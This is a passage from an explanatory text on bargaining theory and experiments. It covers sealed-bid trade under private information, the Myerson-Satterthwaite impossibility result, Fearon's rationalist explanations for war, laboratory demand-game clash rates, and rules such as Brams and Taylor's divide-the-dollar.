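In Ellingsen and Miettinen's theory, the most dangerous case is when commitments sometimes fail, because both players are then predicted to demand everything. The experiment does not test this case, since none of its commitments could fail. The students also had an obvious fair division available, which parties to a territorial dispute or a wage negotiation may lack.

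Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which responders chose both a minimum share and the cost they would pay for accepting less. Proposers conceded more when the cost was high enough to make retreat pointless, as Schelling would have expected. But many responders chose a cost too low to bind them. Responders' choices also did not depend on whether they would see the proposer's own commitment beforehand, which suggests that the danger of a double commitment had little influence on them. That danger may have had some influence in the Jena experiment, where responders committed to about 0.3 euros less when proposers could commit too.

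## How does private information make demands clash?

Bargainers can clash even when each knows exactly what the other would accept, but most know much less. A seller rarely knows the most that a buyer would pay, and the buyer has good reason not to tell her. A higher demand earns her more if he accepts it but makes him less likely to accept.

Suppose a seller owns an object that is worth nothing to her. The most a buyer would pay is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100, and only he knows it. The seller names one price, which he can take or leave. A price of 20 sells 80% of the time and a price of 80 sells 20% of the time, so either earns her 16 on average. Her best price is 50, which earns 25 on average. But half of all buyers refuse it, even though she would have profited from selling to them at any price above zero.

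Even a seller who is uncertain of the buyer's limit may do better to avoid this risk. If she knew that the buyer would pay at least 80, she would charge exactly 80 and always sell. Raising the price to 81 would earn her 1 more per sale, but she would lose one sale in 20, which would cost her about 4 on average. She takes a risk only if the range of possible limits is wide compared with what a safe sale would earn.

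### Sealed bids with private values

In that example, only the seller was unsure. Chatterjee and Samuelson's *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983) studies a sale in which neither side knows the other's limit. Both submit sealed prices, and if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the average of the two.

Let *c* be the seller's cost, meaning the lowest price she could accept without losing by the sale, and let *v* be the object's value to the buyer. Suppose *c* and *v* are independent and each is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium:

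- the seller asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4;
- the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12.

To check the seller's strategy, suppose the buyer follows his. His bids then spread evenly between 1/12 and 3/4. If the seller raises her ask, *a*, by a tiny amount, the price rises by half that amount whenever the bid lies between *a* and 3/4. But she loses a sale worth *a* − *c* to her if the bid was only just high enough. The two effects cancel out when

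(3/4 − *a*)/2 = *a* − *c*,

which gives *a* = 2*c*/3 + 1/4. The same reasoning leads to the buyer's bid. A seller whose cost is above 3/4 never sells, because no bid is that high.

The bid reaches the ask only if 2*v*/3 + 1/12 ≥ 2*c*/3 + 1/4, which simplifies to

*v* − *c* ≥ 1/4.

So the two sides miss every deal that would have created a gain of less than 1/4.

All possible pairs of *c* and *v* form a square with sides of length 1. Trade is worthwhile in the triangle where *v* exceeds *c*, which has an area of 1/2. The parties trade only in a smaller triangle with two sides of length 3/4 and an area of 9/32, so they complete 9/16 of the worthwhile trades and lose the other 7/16, or about 44%.

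The loss in value is much smaller, because the missed deals are the least valuable ones. They would have produced an average gain of about 0.12, compared with 0.5 for the completed deals. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain over all meetings would be 1/6. In this equilibrium it is 9/64, so the parties lose about 16% of the possible gains.

This is a demand game in which neither player knows how much there is to divide. The gain from trade is *v* − *c*, of which the seller demands *a* − *c* = 1/4 − *c*/3 and the buyer demands *v*/3 − 1/12. If *c* = 0.4 and *v* = 0.6, for example, the gain is 0.2, but the two sides demand about 0.117 each, or 0.233 in total, so no sale takes place. When the demands are compatible, trading at the average of the two prices divides any remainder equally.

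Every worthwhile deal would go through if both sides bid honestly, but honest bidding is not an equilibrium. If the buyer always bid his true value, a seller with a cost of 0 would do best to ask for 1/3.

The game has many other equilibria. In one, both sides name 0.5 whenever they could accept that price, and otherwise name a price that rules out a sale. They complete half of the worthwhile trades and get 75% of the possible gains. In another, the seller always asks for 1 and the buyer always bids 0, so they never trade, much like players who both demand the whole 100. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes infinitely many equilibria, ranging from no trade to the best result any procedure could achieve. The 16% loss is therefore a reasonable prediction only if people use the linear bids. People's bids roughly followed that pattern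 in the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*.

### Why no procedure removes the loss

A different procedure might seem able to save the missing trades. The parties could haggle, for instance, or report their values to a mediator. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that nothing of this kind can save all of them under the following conditions:

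- One seller and one buyer bargain over a single indivisible object.
- Each knows only their own valuation. The two valuations are independent, and each can fall anywhere in some interval.
- The two intervals overlap, so trade may or may not be worthwhile.
- Both people are risk-neutral, and the value they place on money does not depend on who ends up with the object.
- Either can stay out if, knowing their own valuation, they expect to lose by taking part.
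- No outsider contributes money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

The proof uses the revelation principle to cover every possible procedure. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both people for their valuations, work out what each would have done in that game, and carry out the result. Neither would gain by lying to the mediator, because lying would amount to switching strategies in the original game, where their strategies were already best responses. The proof therefore only has to show that no procedure in which neither person gains by lying can complete every worthwhile trade.

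Suppose such a procedure existed for values between 0 and 1. A buyer with a value of 0.60 would trade 60% of the time, whenever the seller's cost was lower. A buyer with a value of 0.61 could pretend that his value was 0.60. He would get the same terms as the other buyer but value the object 0.01 more, gaining an extra 0.006 on average. The procedure must give him at least this much extra for telling the truth. Adding up these steps from 0 shows that a buyer with value *v* must expect a gain of at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. Sellers must also expect at least 1/6 on average, so the two sides together need at least 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6 on average.

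An outside mediator could make up the difference by charging the buyer the seller's reported cost and paying the seller the buyer's reported value. Neither person's report would affect their own price, so both could safely tell the truth. But the mediator would lose *v* − *c* on every sale, or 1/6 on average over all meetings. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no smaller subsidy is enough.

Without a subsidy, the procedure must give up some trades. People gain less by lying when they trade less often, so they need smaller rewards for honesty. If the parties forgo all deals worth less than 1/4, the necessary rewards fall to 9/64 in total, exactly the gain from the remaining deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary procedure without a subsidy does better when values are uniformly distributed. The sealed-bid game with linear bids is therefore as efficient as possible in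 this case, even though it loses 44% of worthwhile trades.

Trade can be fully efficient under some conditions, even with private information. If the seller's cost is never above 0.4 and the buyer's value is never below 0.6, both will always accept a price of 0.5. A fixed price can also work if only a few valuations are possible. Suppose the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. The only worthwhile trade is between a seller with a cost of 1 and a buyer with a value of 3, and both would accept a price of 2. But Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that full efficiency becomes impossible if there is even a small chance of costs anywhere from 1 to 4 and values anywhere from 0 to 3.

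The assumption about money is more doubtful. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) let the value of the object depend on a person's wealth and found cases in which every worthwhile trade can take place. In a later version, they conclude that this can happen at realistic levels of risk aversion, even if the parties know much less about each other than about themselves. The theorem is therefore most convincing when the stakes are small compared with what the parties own.

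The theorem applies to any sequence of offers, so it still holds when the parties bargain over more rounds. In the model in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (1984), the parties reveal their limits gradually through their offers, and do so faster if they lose more by waiting. Some of the loss then comes from delay.

### The range of settlements that both sides prefer to war

When the alternative to a deal is fighting, both sides have an additional reason to settle, because war destroys lives and resources. Both would be better off agreeing beforehand on the division they expect the war to produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders ever fail to reach such an agreement.

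Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p* and B wins all of it otherwise. Fighting costs them *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ. If both are risk-neutral, A expects 100*p* − *c*ₐ from war and B expects 100(1 − *p*) − *c*ᵦ. Let *x* be A's share in a peaceful settlement, which leaves 100 − *x* for B. Both states prefer the settlement to war if

100*p* − *c*ₐ < *x* < 100*p* + *c*ᵦ.

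The width of this range is *c*ₐ + *c*ᵦ, the total cost of fighting, so the range exists whenever war is costly. In Fearon's example, each side has an even chance of winning and a fighting cost of 20. War is worth 30 to each, so both would rather accept any division that gives A between 30 and 70 than fight. A stronger army shifts the range but does not eliminate it. If A's chance of winning rises to 70%, the range runs from 50 to 90. The range is wider if leaders dislike risk.

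In the demand game, war corresponds to a disagreement point of (30, 30), and the range contains the divisions that both sides prefer to war. Even when the range is wide, demands can still clash, as 60 and 50 would. Fearon's basic model rules out this mistake because A moves first and B sees what A has taken before deciding whether to fight. If A knows B's limit, it takes the most that B will accept. Fearon's claim that war between rational states must come from private information or unenforceable agreements therefore depends partly on the order of moves.

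### Doubts about strength and resolve

Each side may privately believe that it is likely to win. If war costs each side 20 and both put their chances at 75%, each expects 55 from war and will accept nothing less. These minimums total 110, which is more than the 100 available, so no peaceful division satisfies both. At these costs, this happens whenever the two estimates sum to more than 140%.

Fearon argues that disagreement about each side's chances of victory needs further explanation. Rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, and a leader who meets a confident opponent should wonder what the opponent knows. He also knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis lowered their estimate of their own chances because the other side stood firm. They revised their views of an opponent's willingness to fight much more often. Private information about resolve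 is therefore the better-supported explanation, and differences in military estimates may come more from the limits of human reasoning.

War can also occur when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose each has an even chance of winning, and fighting would cost A 20. B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40, and only B knows it. B accepts A's demand of *x* if B's cost of fighting is at least *x* − 50, and fights otherwise.

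| A's demand | Risk of war | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 50 |
| 60 | 25% | 52.5 |
| 70 | 50% | 50 |
| 80 | 75% | 42.5 |

A does best by demanding 60, although a demand of 50 would be safe. If B's cost turns out to be 5, B will accept no less than 45, so the two demands total 105 and the states fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this a risk-return trade-off. The seller faced the same trade-off when choosing a price. A more vulnerable state takes less risk. In this example, A would demand only 50 if war cost it 40 or more.

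The model gives the probability that a dispute will end in war, but it can't identify which disputes will. *War Is in the Error Term* therefore argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute meeting them ends in war is a matter of chance.

### Would sharing information be enough?

If A knew B's cost in this example, it would demand almost exactly the most B would accept, and there would be no war. B could try to prevent a war by announcing its cost, but whatever its true cost, it would make the announcement that leads to the smallest demand, so A ignores it. Fearon proves that if talk is free and A does not choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand as it would without talk, and the risk of war stays the same.

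Proof would solve the problem of trust, but B would still have little reason to provide it, because A would then offer B only what it could get by fighting. If B's cost is 5, it gets 45 by fighting and would get the same 45 by settling after revealing its cost. If its cost is 30, it gets 40 by keeping quiet and would get 20 after revealing it. Complete disclosure would prevent every war and raise A's average payoff from 52.5 to 70, but it would lower B's from 41.25 to 30 unless A could promise not to exploit what it learned.

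Fearon finds this difficulty in the July 1914 crisis. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings because Russia had an incentive to make them whether or not it would fight. Germany's Secretary of State had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

States can make their statements more believable by taking steps that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops or making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. These steps are convincing because they have serious drawbacks for the state that takes them, and often because they make war more likely. A state may therefore have to run a real risk of war to show that it is willing to fight.

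A party may also have reasons to hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. It might have won concessions by convincing Russia that its chances were this good, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims alone, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

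### Agreements that nobody can enforce

Private information also fails to explain some wars. Powell notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually understood each other's strength and determination. He argues that Britain went to war with Germany in 1939 after becoming *more* certain about Hitler's aims, because it was unwilling to satisfy them.

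Fearon's second explanation is that a side may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose A and B divide 100 this year and another 100 next year. The winner of a war takes everything from then on, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 20. A has a 20% chance of winning a war this year, but a 70% chance next year. B expects 140 from fighting now (80% of 200, minus 20), and A expects 20. Both would prefer a peaceful deal that gave B all 100 this year and each side 50 next year.

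But A would not keep this deal. By next year, war would be worth only 10 to B, so A could demand 90. Even if A conceded everything this year, B could count on only 110 in total. B therefore attacks now to avoid the poor terms it would have to accept once A was stronger, although both sides know all the facts and neither expects the other to start a war next year.

A large advantage from striking first causes a similar problem. If the attacker wins 75% of the time, each side expects 55 from a surprise attack. A peaceful division would have to give each side at least 55, which is impossible with only 100 to divide. Both would still prefer an equal split to a war in which they attacked simultaneously, but neither could trust the other to respect the split.

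The demand game leaves out this problem, because Nash assumed that an umpire enforces any compatible demands. Without an umpire, the feasible set should contain only agreements that both sides would keep. In the two-year example, none of these gives B as much as fighting now, so reducing the demands cannot prevent the war. The parties fight because they cannot bind themselves to a deal, whereas in Schelling's tactics they clash because they can bind themselves to demands.

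### Goods that cannot be shared

Fearon's third explanation is that some goods cannot be divided. If A and B dispute a throne worth 100 to each, the only possible settlements are 100–0 and 0–100. Neither falls in the range from 30 to 70, so one side always prefers to fight.

Fearon finds this less convincing than his other explanations. The side that gets the throne could pay the other or concede another issue. The two sides could also draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did when allocating construction contracts among their families. A coin toss for the throne is worth 50 to each side, compared with 30 from war. Such arrangements are often politically unacceptable, but that makes politics the obstacle rather than the nature of the good.

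Powell treats indivisibility as another problem of enforcement. Before the coin lands, both sides prefer the toss to war. Afterwards, the loser has nothing and could expect 30 from fighting, so it has no reason to accept the result. If an umpire could enforce the result, the dispute would have a peaceful solution. Nash assumed this kind of enforcement when he allowed players to reach intermediate payoffs by tossing a coin.

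## How often do people's demands clash in experiments?

In laboratory bargaining games played for money, clash rates have ranged from about 5% to about 65%. Clashes are rarest when two people in equal positions divide a sum that splits easily in half. They are more common when one person has a reason to ask for more, and most common when an equal division is impossible and nothing indicates who should yield.

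### Dividing money from equal positions

In *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining*, Fischer, Güth and colleagues (2006) had 60 people in Berlin, nearly all economics or business students, play 60 rounds of a game close to the demand game. In each round, randomly matched pairs divided 100 points worth €0.50. The first player named a demand, and both players knew how likely the second player was to see it. If the second player saw the demand, they could only accept or refuse it, as in the ultimatum game. Otherwise they named their own demand without seeing the first, as in the demand game.

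When the second player had only a 10% chance of learning the first demand, the game was almost symmetric. First players asked for 50.3 on average, and second players who chose blindly asked for 49.5. The most common demand in both roles was 50. Demands clashed in 25 of 369 blind rounds, or 7%. When the chance was 30%, they clashed in 5%.

The Nash bargaining solution predicts an equal division here, but so do Young's model of conventions and most ideas of fairness, so the result cannot tell us which of them is right. It does count against mixed equilibria. If both players mixed between demands of 42.5 and 57.5, they would also clash in 7% of meetings, but nobody would ask for 50. They could add 50 to the mixture. If *a* is the lowest demand, the condition that all demands earn the same then gives 50 a probability of

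*a*/50 − *a*/(100 − *a*),

which never exceeds about 17%. Including more demands between *a* and 50 only lowers this figure. In Berlin, most first players asked for 50 when the second player was unlikely to learn their demand.

Noisy choice explains the clashes somewhat better, since mistakes around an equal division would occasionally produce them. But people who try to avoid clashes should err towards asking for too little, and the first players asked for slightly more than 50 on average. The small chance that their demands would be seen may explain this, because it gave them a reason to ask for more.

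### Two ideas of a fair share

An irrelevant detail can make an equal split less attractive. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) describes a 1992 experiment in which Judith Mehta and two colleagues dealt two players four cards each from a pack of four aces and four twos. The aces were worth £10 together and nothing apart, so a player with one ace was needed just as much as a player with three. The players had to pool their aces and then simultaneously demand shares of the £10.

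When both players held two aces, 95% of them demanded £5. If they were paired at random, at most about 10% of pairs would clash. When the aces were divided three to one, the demands spread out:

| Demand | Players with three aces | Players with one ace |
|---|---|---|
| £7.50 | 12% | not reported |
| £6 | 24% | not reported |
| £5 | 52% | 48% |
| £2.50 | not reported | 33% |

With random pairing, these figures imply that demands would clash in at least 17% of meetings, when a player with three aces asks for £6 or £7.50 and the other asks for £5. In another 17%, one player would ask for £5 and the other for £2.50, leaving a quarter of the money unclaimed. Only 4% of pairs would ask for exactly £7.50 and £2.50.

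The players would have done better to ignore the aces. Against these opponents, a player with three aces would have earned at least £4.05 on average by asking for £5, and at most £3.90 by asking for £7.50. A seeming compromise of £6 would have earned at most £3.12, because it clashes with every demand for £5. A player with one ace would have earned at least £2.60 by asking for £5, and at most £2.50 by asking for £2.50. So even a cue that everyone notices can increase breakdown if only some people act on it.

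Roth's experiments with 100 lottery tickets test Nash's theory more sharply. If losing has a utility of 0 and winning a utility of 100, a player's expected utility equals the number of tickets they hold, whatever the prize is worth and however cautious the player is. The Nash solution is therefore always 50 tickets each, and learning about the other player's prize should not affect the division.

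In a 1979 experiment by Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf, pairs bargained over lottery tickets that determined each player's chance of winning their own prize. Equal splits of the tickets were particularly common when each player knew only their own prize. When both knew both prizes, they often divided the tickets so that their expected winnings were equal. Roth and Keith Murnighan varied who knew the prizes in a 1982 experiment, and found that agreements moved towards equal expected winnings only if the player with the smaller prize knew both. That player gains from comparing the prizes, but can ask for more tickets as compensation only after learning that the other prize is larger.

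A wish for equal earnings may be part of the explanation, but in a 1981 experiment by Roth, Malouf and Murnighan, players who did not know the monetary value of their chips still tended to equalise their expected winnings in chips. These results fit focal points better than Nash's axioms, since the agreement depended on which kind of equality the players could see. Crawford reports disagreement rates of 8% to 33% for such experiments, which are higher than in the nearly symmetric Berlin rounds, as one would expect if people had two standards to choose from. However, the procedures also differed, because Roth's players bargained for a fixed time instead of making a single demand.

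### When one person has less to lose

Bargainers often differ in what they would get without a deal. Suppose two people are dividing 100, and the first would get 30 if they disagreed and the second 10. The Nash solution gives each player the disagreement payoff plus half of the remaining 60, so they divide the money 60–40. In general, the first player's share is

50 + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2.

Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, tested how people respond to such differences. For each game, they drew new disagreement payoffs at random and changed the opponents. Both players knew the amount available and both disagreement payoffs. People responded to their own and the other person's disagreement payoffs only about half as much as theory predicts. If the Nash solution is the prediction, the example would end near 55–45 instead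 of 60–40.

Anbarci and Feltovich found this weak response in the demand game and in a related game with free-form bargaining, in early and late rounds, and after moderate changes in the stakes. They show that standard models of self-interested players cannot explain it, even if those players dislike risk. Models that allow for noisy choices had mixed success at best. A simple model in which people also care about the other person's payoff explained the main results.

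If both people respond to a difference in bargaining position half as much as they should, their demands can still be compatible, such as 55 and 45. Their demands clash if the person in the stronger position takes full advantage of it while the other insists on equal shares.

People may hesitate to exploit an advantage that an experimenter gave them by chance, so Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, made participants earn their disagreement payoffs. About a quarter of the time, one person's disagreement payoff was more than half of the total. If the total is 100, someone who can get 60 without a deal would lose by accepting 50, and the Nash solution would give that person 80 if the other would get nothing without a deal. Participants still made too little use of their positions. The habit of splitting equally thus seems to influence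 bargaining even when an equal split would leave one person worse off than no deal.

### Objects on a table

Two people can nearly always divide a sum of money in half, but Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, made an equal split impossible in some of their games by using discs of different values. Two players saw a grid with one player's base on the left, the other's on the right, and the discs scattered between. Each player claimed discs without seeing the other's claims. Each received the value of the discs they had claimed, unless both had claimed at least one of the same discs, in which case neither received anything. The players played 24 such games without learning the results in between.

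The simplest games had two discs. In some, one disc lay near each base, which suggested that each player should take the nearer one. In others, each disc was equally far from both bases. The review by Isoni and colleagues gives the share of the available money that players could expect to earn. With two discs, this share is almost the same as the rate of agreement, because players hardly ever claimed nothing, so the breakdown rates below are derived from it. The last column gives the prediction of the mixed equilibrium, in which each player claims the more valuable disc with probability *L*/(*L* + *S*), where *L* is the value of that disc and *S* is the value of the other.

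| Values of the discs | Breakdown, one disc near each player | Breakdown, no visual cue | Mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 and £5 | 16% | 53% | 50% |
| £6 and £5 | 35% | 51% | 50% |
| £8 and £3 | 49% | 54% | 60% |
| £10 and £1 | 63% | 65% | 83% |

Breakdown is more common here than in the ordinary demand game, partly because players can clash even when both make the modest claim. If both claim the £3 disc, they get nothing.

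Without a visual cue, the mixed equilibrium comes close to the observed rate of disagreement when the discs have similar values. This is weak support for the equilibrium, since people who picked a disc at random would also fail to agree half the time. When the values were £10 and £1, players failed to agree much less often than the mixed equilibrium predicts, so more of them must have settled for the £1 disc than self-interested players would in that equilibrium.

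The visual cue helped a great deal when the discs were equally valuable, but hardly at all when one was worth ten times as much as the other. Schelling expected people to accept an arbitrary disadvantage if the alternative was no deal, but they did so only when the disadvantage was small. In a related 2008 experiment by Crawford and two colleagues, players were even less willing to accept one. They chose between two divisions labelled X and Y and were paid only if they chose the same one. When both divisions gave each player $5, X was prominent enough that randomly matched players would have coordinated 64% of the time. When one player got $5.10 and the other $5, the figure dropped to 38%. Players whom X favoured chose it less often than the others did.

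The main obstacle was conflict over which agreement to choose, since inequality alone does not explain these failures. The review describes a later game in which one player received more than the other at either meeting point, but neither player had a reason to prefer one point over the other. Players coordinated better in this game than when they wanted different outcomes, even if one got 17 and the other only 4.

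Hiding the other person's payoffs does not remove this obstacle. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) showed players only their own values for the discs. These values could not help them coordinate, because a player could not tell whether the other wanted the same disc. Players still let the values influence their claims, and the visual cues had little effect on how often they agreed.

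Knowing the other player's gender can also influence who yields. In a Swedish experiment that Håkan Holm published in 2000, both men and women pressed harder for their preferred outcome when they knew the other player was a woman. This helped mixed pairs coordinate, to the woman's disadvantage, but made clashes between two women more likely, much as in one of Axtell and colleagues' simulations. However, Holm's participants had real attitudes about gender, so they may not have used it only as a signal.

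### Losing only the contested objects

*Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025) reports another version of the experiment, which the researchers ran at the same time. Its 100 participants played the same 24 games under a milder rule. If both players claimed a disc, they lost only that disc, and each kept any other discs that only they had claimed. One game, chosen at random, determined their pay, which averaged £7.21 including £5 for attending.

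Under this rule, a selfish player should always claim every disc, because claiming an extra disc wins it if the other player has left it and otherwise leaves the claimant no worse off. But if both players do this, both get nothing. Depending on the game, between 35% and 63% of people claimed every disc. Most of the others claimed discs worth about half of the total value, favouring those on their own side.

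*Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* explains these restrained claims by team reasoning. A person who reasons this way asks which pair of choices would be best for the two players together, and then carries out their own part. The experiment is strong evidence against the view that everyone simply chooses the best response to what they expect, because claiming everything is never unprofitable, whatever a player expects the other to do. It is weaker evidence that the restrained players used team reasoning, because someone who disliked taking money from a stranger would make many of the same claims.

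The milder rule did not make bargaining more efficient. When the most equal division was £5–£5 or £6–£5, players could expect to earn 42% of the money on average. In the 2013 experiment, where any overlap destroyed everything, the figure for two discs with these values was between 47% and 84%. The comparison is rough because the two averages cover different sets of tables, but the likely reason is that players claim more when they risk less by claiming too much.

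### What messages and contracts change

People in most of these experiments could not talk to each other. *The role of strategic uncertainty in games* (Feltovich and Swierzbinski, 2011) compared three versions of a demand game in which one player could leave for an outside option. In the basic version, the players could not communicate. In the second, they could exchange non-binding messages before bargaining. In the third, they could also propose and accept binding contracts.

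Messages improved the results, and contracts improved them further. Players received more of the available money, took the outside option less often, and less often asked for too little. A player who does not know what the other will demand may ask for only 40 to be safe, but talking first can make it safe to ask for 50. Feltovich and Swierzbinski also found that the versions led to different types of agreement, so communication affected the terms of deals as well as their number.

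Both players in these games wanted to avoid a clash and neither needed to prove a hidden limit, so non-binding talk is more useful here than in Fearon's crisis model, where a state gains by exaggerating its resolve. Talk is especially effective when it settles who will yield. In a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, described by Isoni and colleagues, two players had to choose the same one of two outcomes. One outcome gave 600 points to the first player and 200 to the second, and the other reversed these amounts. The first player's preferred outcome came about in 19% of games without communication, and in 96% when the first player could send a non-binding message.

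When people can see each other's claims as they bargain, visual cues matter much less. In a 2014 version of the disc experiment, players had 90 seconds to change their claims while both sets appeared on their screens. They rarely left discs unclaimed, and they looked for the most equal agreement that used every disc. The positions of the discs mattered mainly when several agreements met both criteria equally well, and then influenced who got the larger share.

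### When one demand may become known

The Berlin experiment also shows what happens when a person makes a demand that the other will probably, but not certainly, learn. A first player who expects to be seen is close to the position of a proposer in the ultimatum game, and can ask for more. To predict how much more, Fischer and colleagues used risk dominance, a criterion that selects the equilibrium that is safest for players who are unsure which one the other expects. If *w* is the chance that the second player learns the demand, the first should ask for

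100/(2 − *w*).

This rises from 50 when the demand will certainly stay hidden to 100 when it will certainly become known.

| Chance of learning the first demand | Predicted first demand | Average first demand | Average blind second demand | Clashes when the second player was blind | Refusals when the second player saw the demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.6 | 50.3 | 49.5 | 7% | 0% |
| 30% | 58.8 | 50.5 | 49.0 | 5% | 1% |
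| 70% | 76.9 | 55.7 | 47.8 | 38% | 11% |
| 90% | 90.9 | 58.6 | 44.9 | 43% | 22% |

First players adjusted their demands in the predicted direction, but only by about 8 points instead of 38. Even this was enough to cause many clashes. When the second player had a 70% chance of learning the first player's demand, 47% of first players asked for more than half, while second players who had not seen the demand still most often asked for exactly half. The highest clash rate, 43%, comes from only 49 rounds, because few second players had to choose without seeing the demand when the chance of learning it was 90%.

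Blind clashes and refusals have different causes. A blind second player may want a deal but misjudge what is left. A second player who sees the demand knows exactly how much they will lose by refusing, so uncertainty cannot explain why 22% refused when the chance was 90%. The average offer they turned down was 33 points. People also often reject low offers in ordinary ultimatum games, which suggests that they dislike unfair treatment enough to give up money.

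Players moved closer to equal division with experience. First players lowered their demands over the 60 rounds, most when their demands were likely to become known. The share of first players whose typical demand was the same regardless of the chance that it would become known rose from 20% in the first 20 rounds to 43% in the last 20. A breakdown in one round had no measurable effect on the first player's demand in the next, so first players seem to have learned gradually.

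Moving first gave hardly any advantage in Berlin if the second player was unlikely to see the demand. In Cooper's experiment, players reached the outcome the first mover preferred in 62% of games when the second mover did not learn the first choice, compared with 19% when they chose simultaneously. The Berlin players could ask for half, but Cooper's players could not divide the points equally and used the order of moves to decide who would get more.

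### Do the results apply to larger disputes?

The exact rates of breakdown are unlikely to apply outside the laboratory, since experimenters can change them several-fold by moving two discs on a screen. The conditions that raise or lower the rates are a better guide, but the evidence for them also comes from games with small stakes. The average offer that second players refused in Berlin was worth about 17 cents, so refusing an unfair offer cost them little.

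Changing the stakes within the range that experimenters can afford has made little difference. Besides Anbarci and Feltovich's result, the review by Isoni and colleagues cites a 2015 study by Melanie Parravano and Odile Poulsen, who divided all payoffs by ten in one condition and tripled them in another. Higher stakes made players rely more on prominent labels when their interests coincided, but not when they conflicted. Even when tripled, payoffs of a few dollars are far smaller than the stakes in a wage or border dispute, so this evidence supports only modest extrapolation.

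How often demands clash also depends on who is playing. Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing found in 2014 that players in India were more likely than players in the United States to follow a label pointing to an unequal outcome, while players in the United States responded more to a label on the equal outcome. Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng found in 2019 that groups of two followed prominent cues more often than individuals did, especially when the payoffs were similar. A rate measured among individual students at one university may therefore be too high or too low for a negotiation between two delegations.

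Economists also disagree about why people in these experiments behave as they do. Navarro and Veszteg (2020) write that bargaining "remains a black box", with some researchers attributing the results to strategic reasoning and others to concern for other people's payoffs. These explanations lead to different predictions outside the experiments. People who ask for half because it is the safest way to coordinate should stop once another division becomes the obvious one, while those who consider half fair may insist on it against a stronger opponent, even if bargaining breaks down.

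In most of the experiments above, players whose demands clashed missed out only on money they did not yet have. Sieberg and others (2013) instead studied bargaining in which disagreement led to a costly contest, and conflict persisted at every balance of power.

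## Can the rules be changed so that clashing demands do less harm?

In most of these experiments, a clash destroyed everything because the experimenter had chosen that rule, and a court or mediator could choose another. In *Punishing greediness in Divide-the-dollar games*, Rachmilevitch (2016) names two defects that have led economists to rewrite the rules of the demand game: every division of the money is an equilibrium, and asking for slightly too much wastes the whole sum. Nash's smoothing deals with both, but it assumes uncertainty that the players may not have. The rules below change what happens after a clash, which the parties or an umpire can settle in advance.

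### Imposing an equal split

If an umpire divides the 100 equally whenever demands clash, a player who demands 100 is sure of at least 50. The other player either asks for something, which leads to the equal split, or asks for nothing, which leaves the full 100. So neither player can get less than 50 in equilibrium, and because only 100 is available, every equilibrium gives each player exactly 50.

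But the players no longer have any reason to avoid a clash. A demand of 50 always yields 50. A demand of 60 yields 60 if the other player asks for 40 or less, and 50 otherwise, so demanding 60 is never worse than demanding 50 and is sometimes better. Two demands of 100 are also an equilibrium, and the umpire learns nothing from them.

An umpire who imposes a division must already know the right one. For example, a player who could get 60 without a deal would be worse off with an imposed 50.

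A penalty would give the players a reason to avoid clashes. Suppose the umpire destroys 20 after a clash and gives each player 40. This amounts to moving the disagreement point to (40, 40). Any agreed division that gives both players at least 40 is now an equilibrium, so the range of equilibrium divisions is narrower but still contains more than one. The penalty also allows clashes to be equilibria at lower demands. If both players demand 60, each gets 40 and neither can gain by asking for less, whereas in the original game a clash was an equilibrium only if both demanded everything. In *(In)efficiency and equitability of equilibrium outcomes in a family of bargaining games*, Karagözoğlu, Keskin and Sağlam (2022) study a family of such rules, in which part of the money may disappear after a clash and the players share the rest as creditors share a bankrupt's assets.

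### Paying the more modest player first

In 1994, Steven Brams and Alan Taylor proposed several new versions of the game, which they called divide-the-dollar. In one version, when the demands clash, the player with the lower demand gets that amount and the other gets what is left. For example, if the players demand 60 and 70 cents, they get 60 and 40 cents. If the clashing demands are equal, the players split the dollar equally.

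Each player now wants to demand slightly less than the other. If both demand 80, each gets 50, but either could get 79 by asking for 79. This undercutting stops only at 50. An unequal agreement such as 60–40 also fails, because the player with 40 can ask for 50 and be paid first. Rachmilevitch proves that two demands of 50 are the only equilibrium if players can name any fraction. If they can name only whole units, there are a few other equilibria, such as two demands of 51, but each player still gets 50.

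Brams and Taylor called a rule reasonable if it meets five conditions:

- Players with equal demands get equal amounts.
- Nobody gets more than they demanded.
- Compatible demands are paid in full.
- After a clash, the players still receive the whole sum between them.
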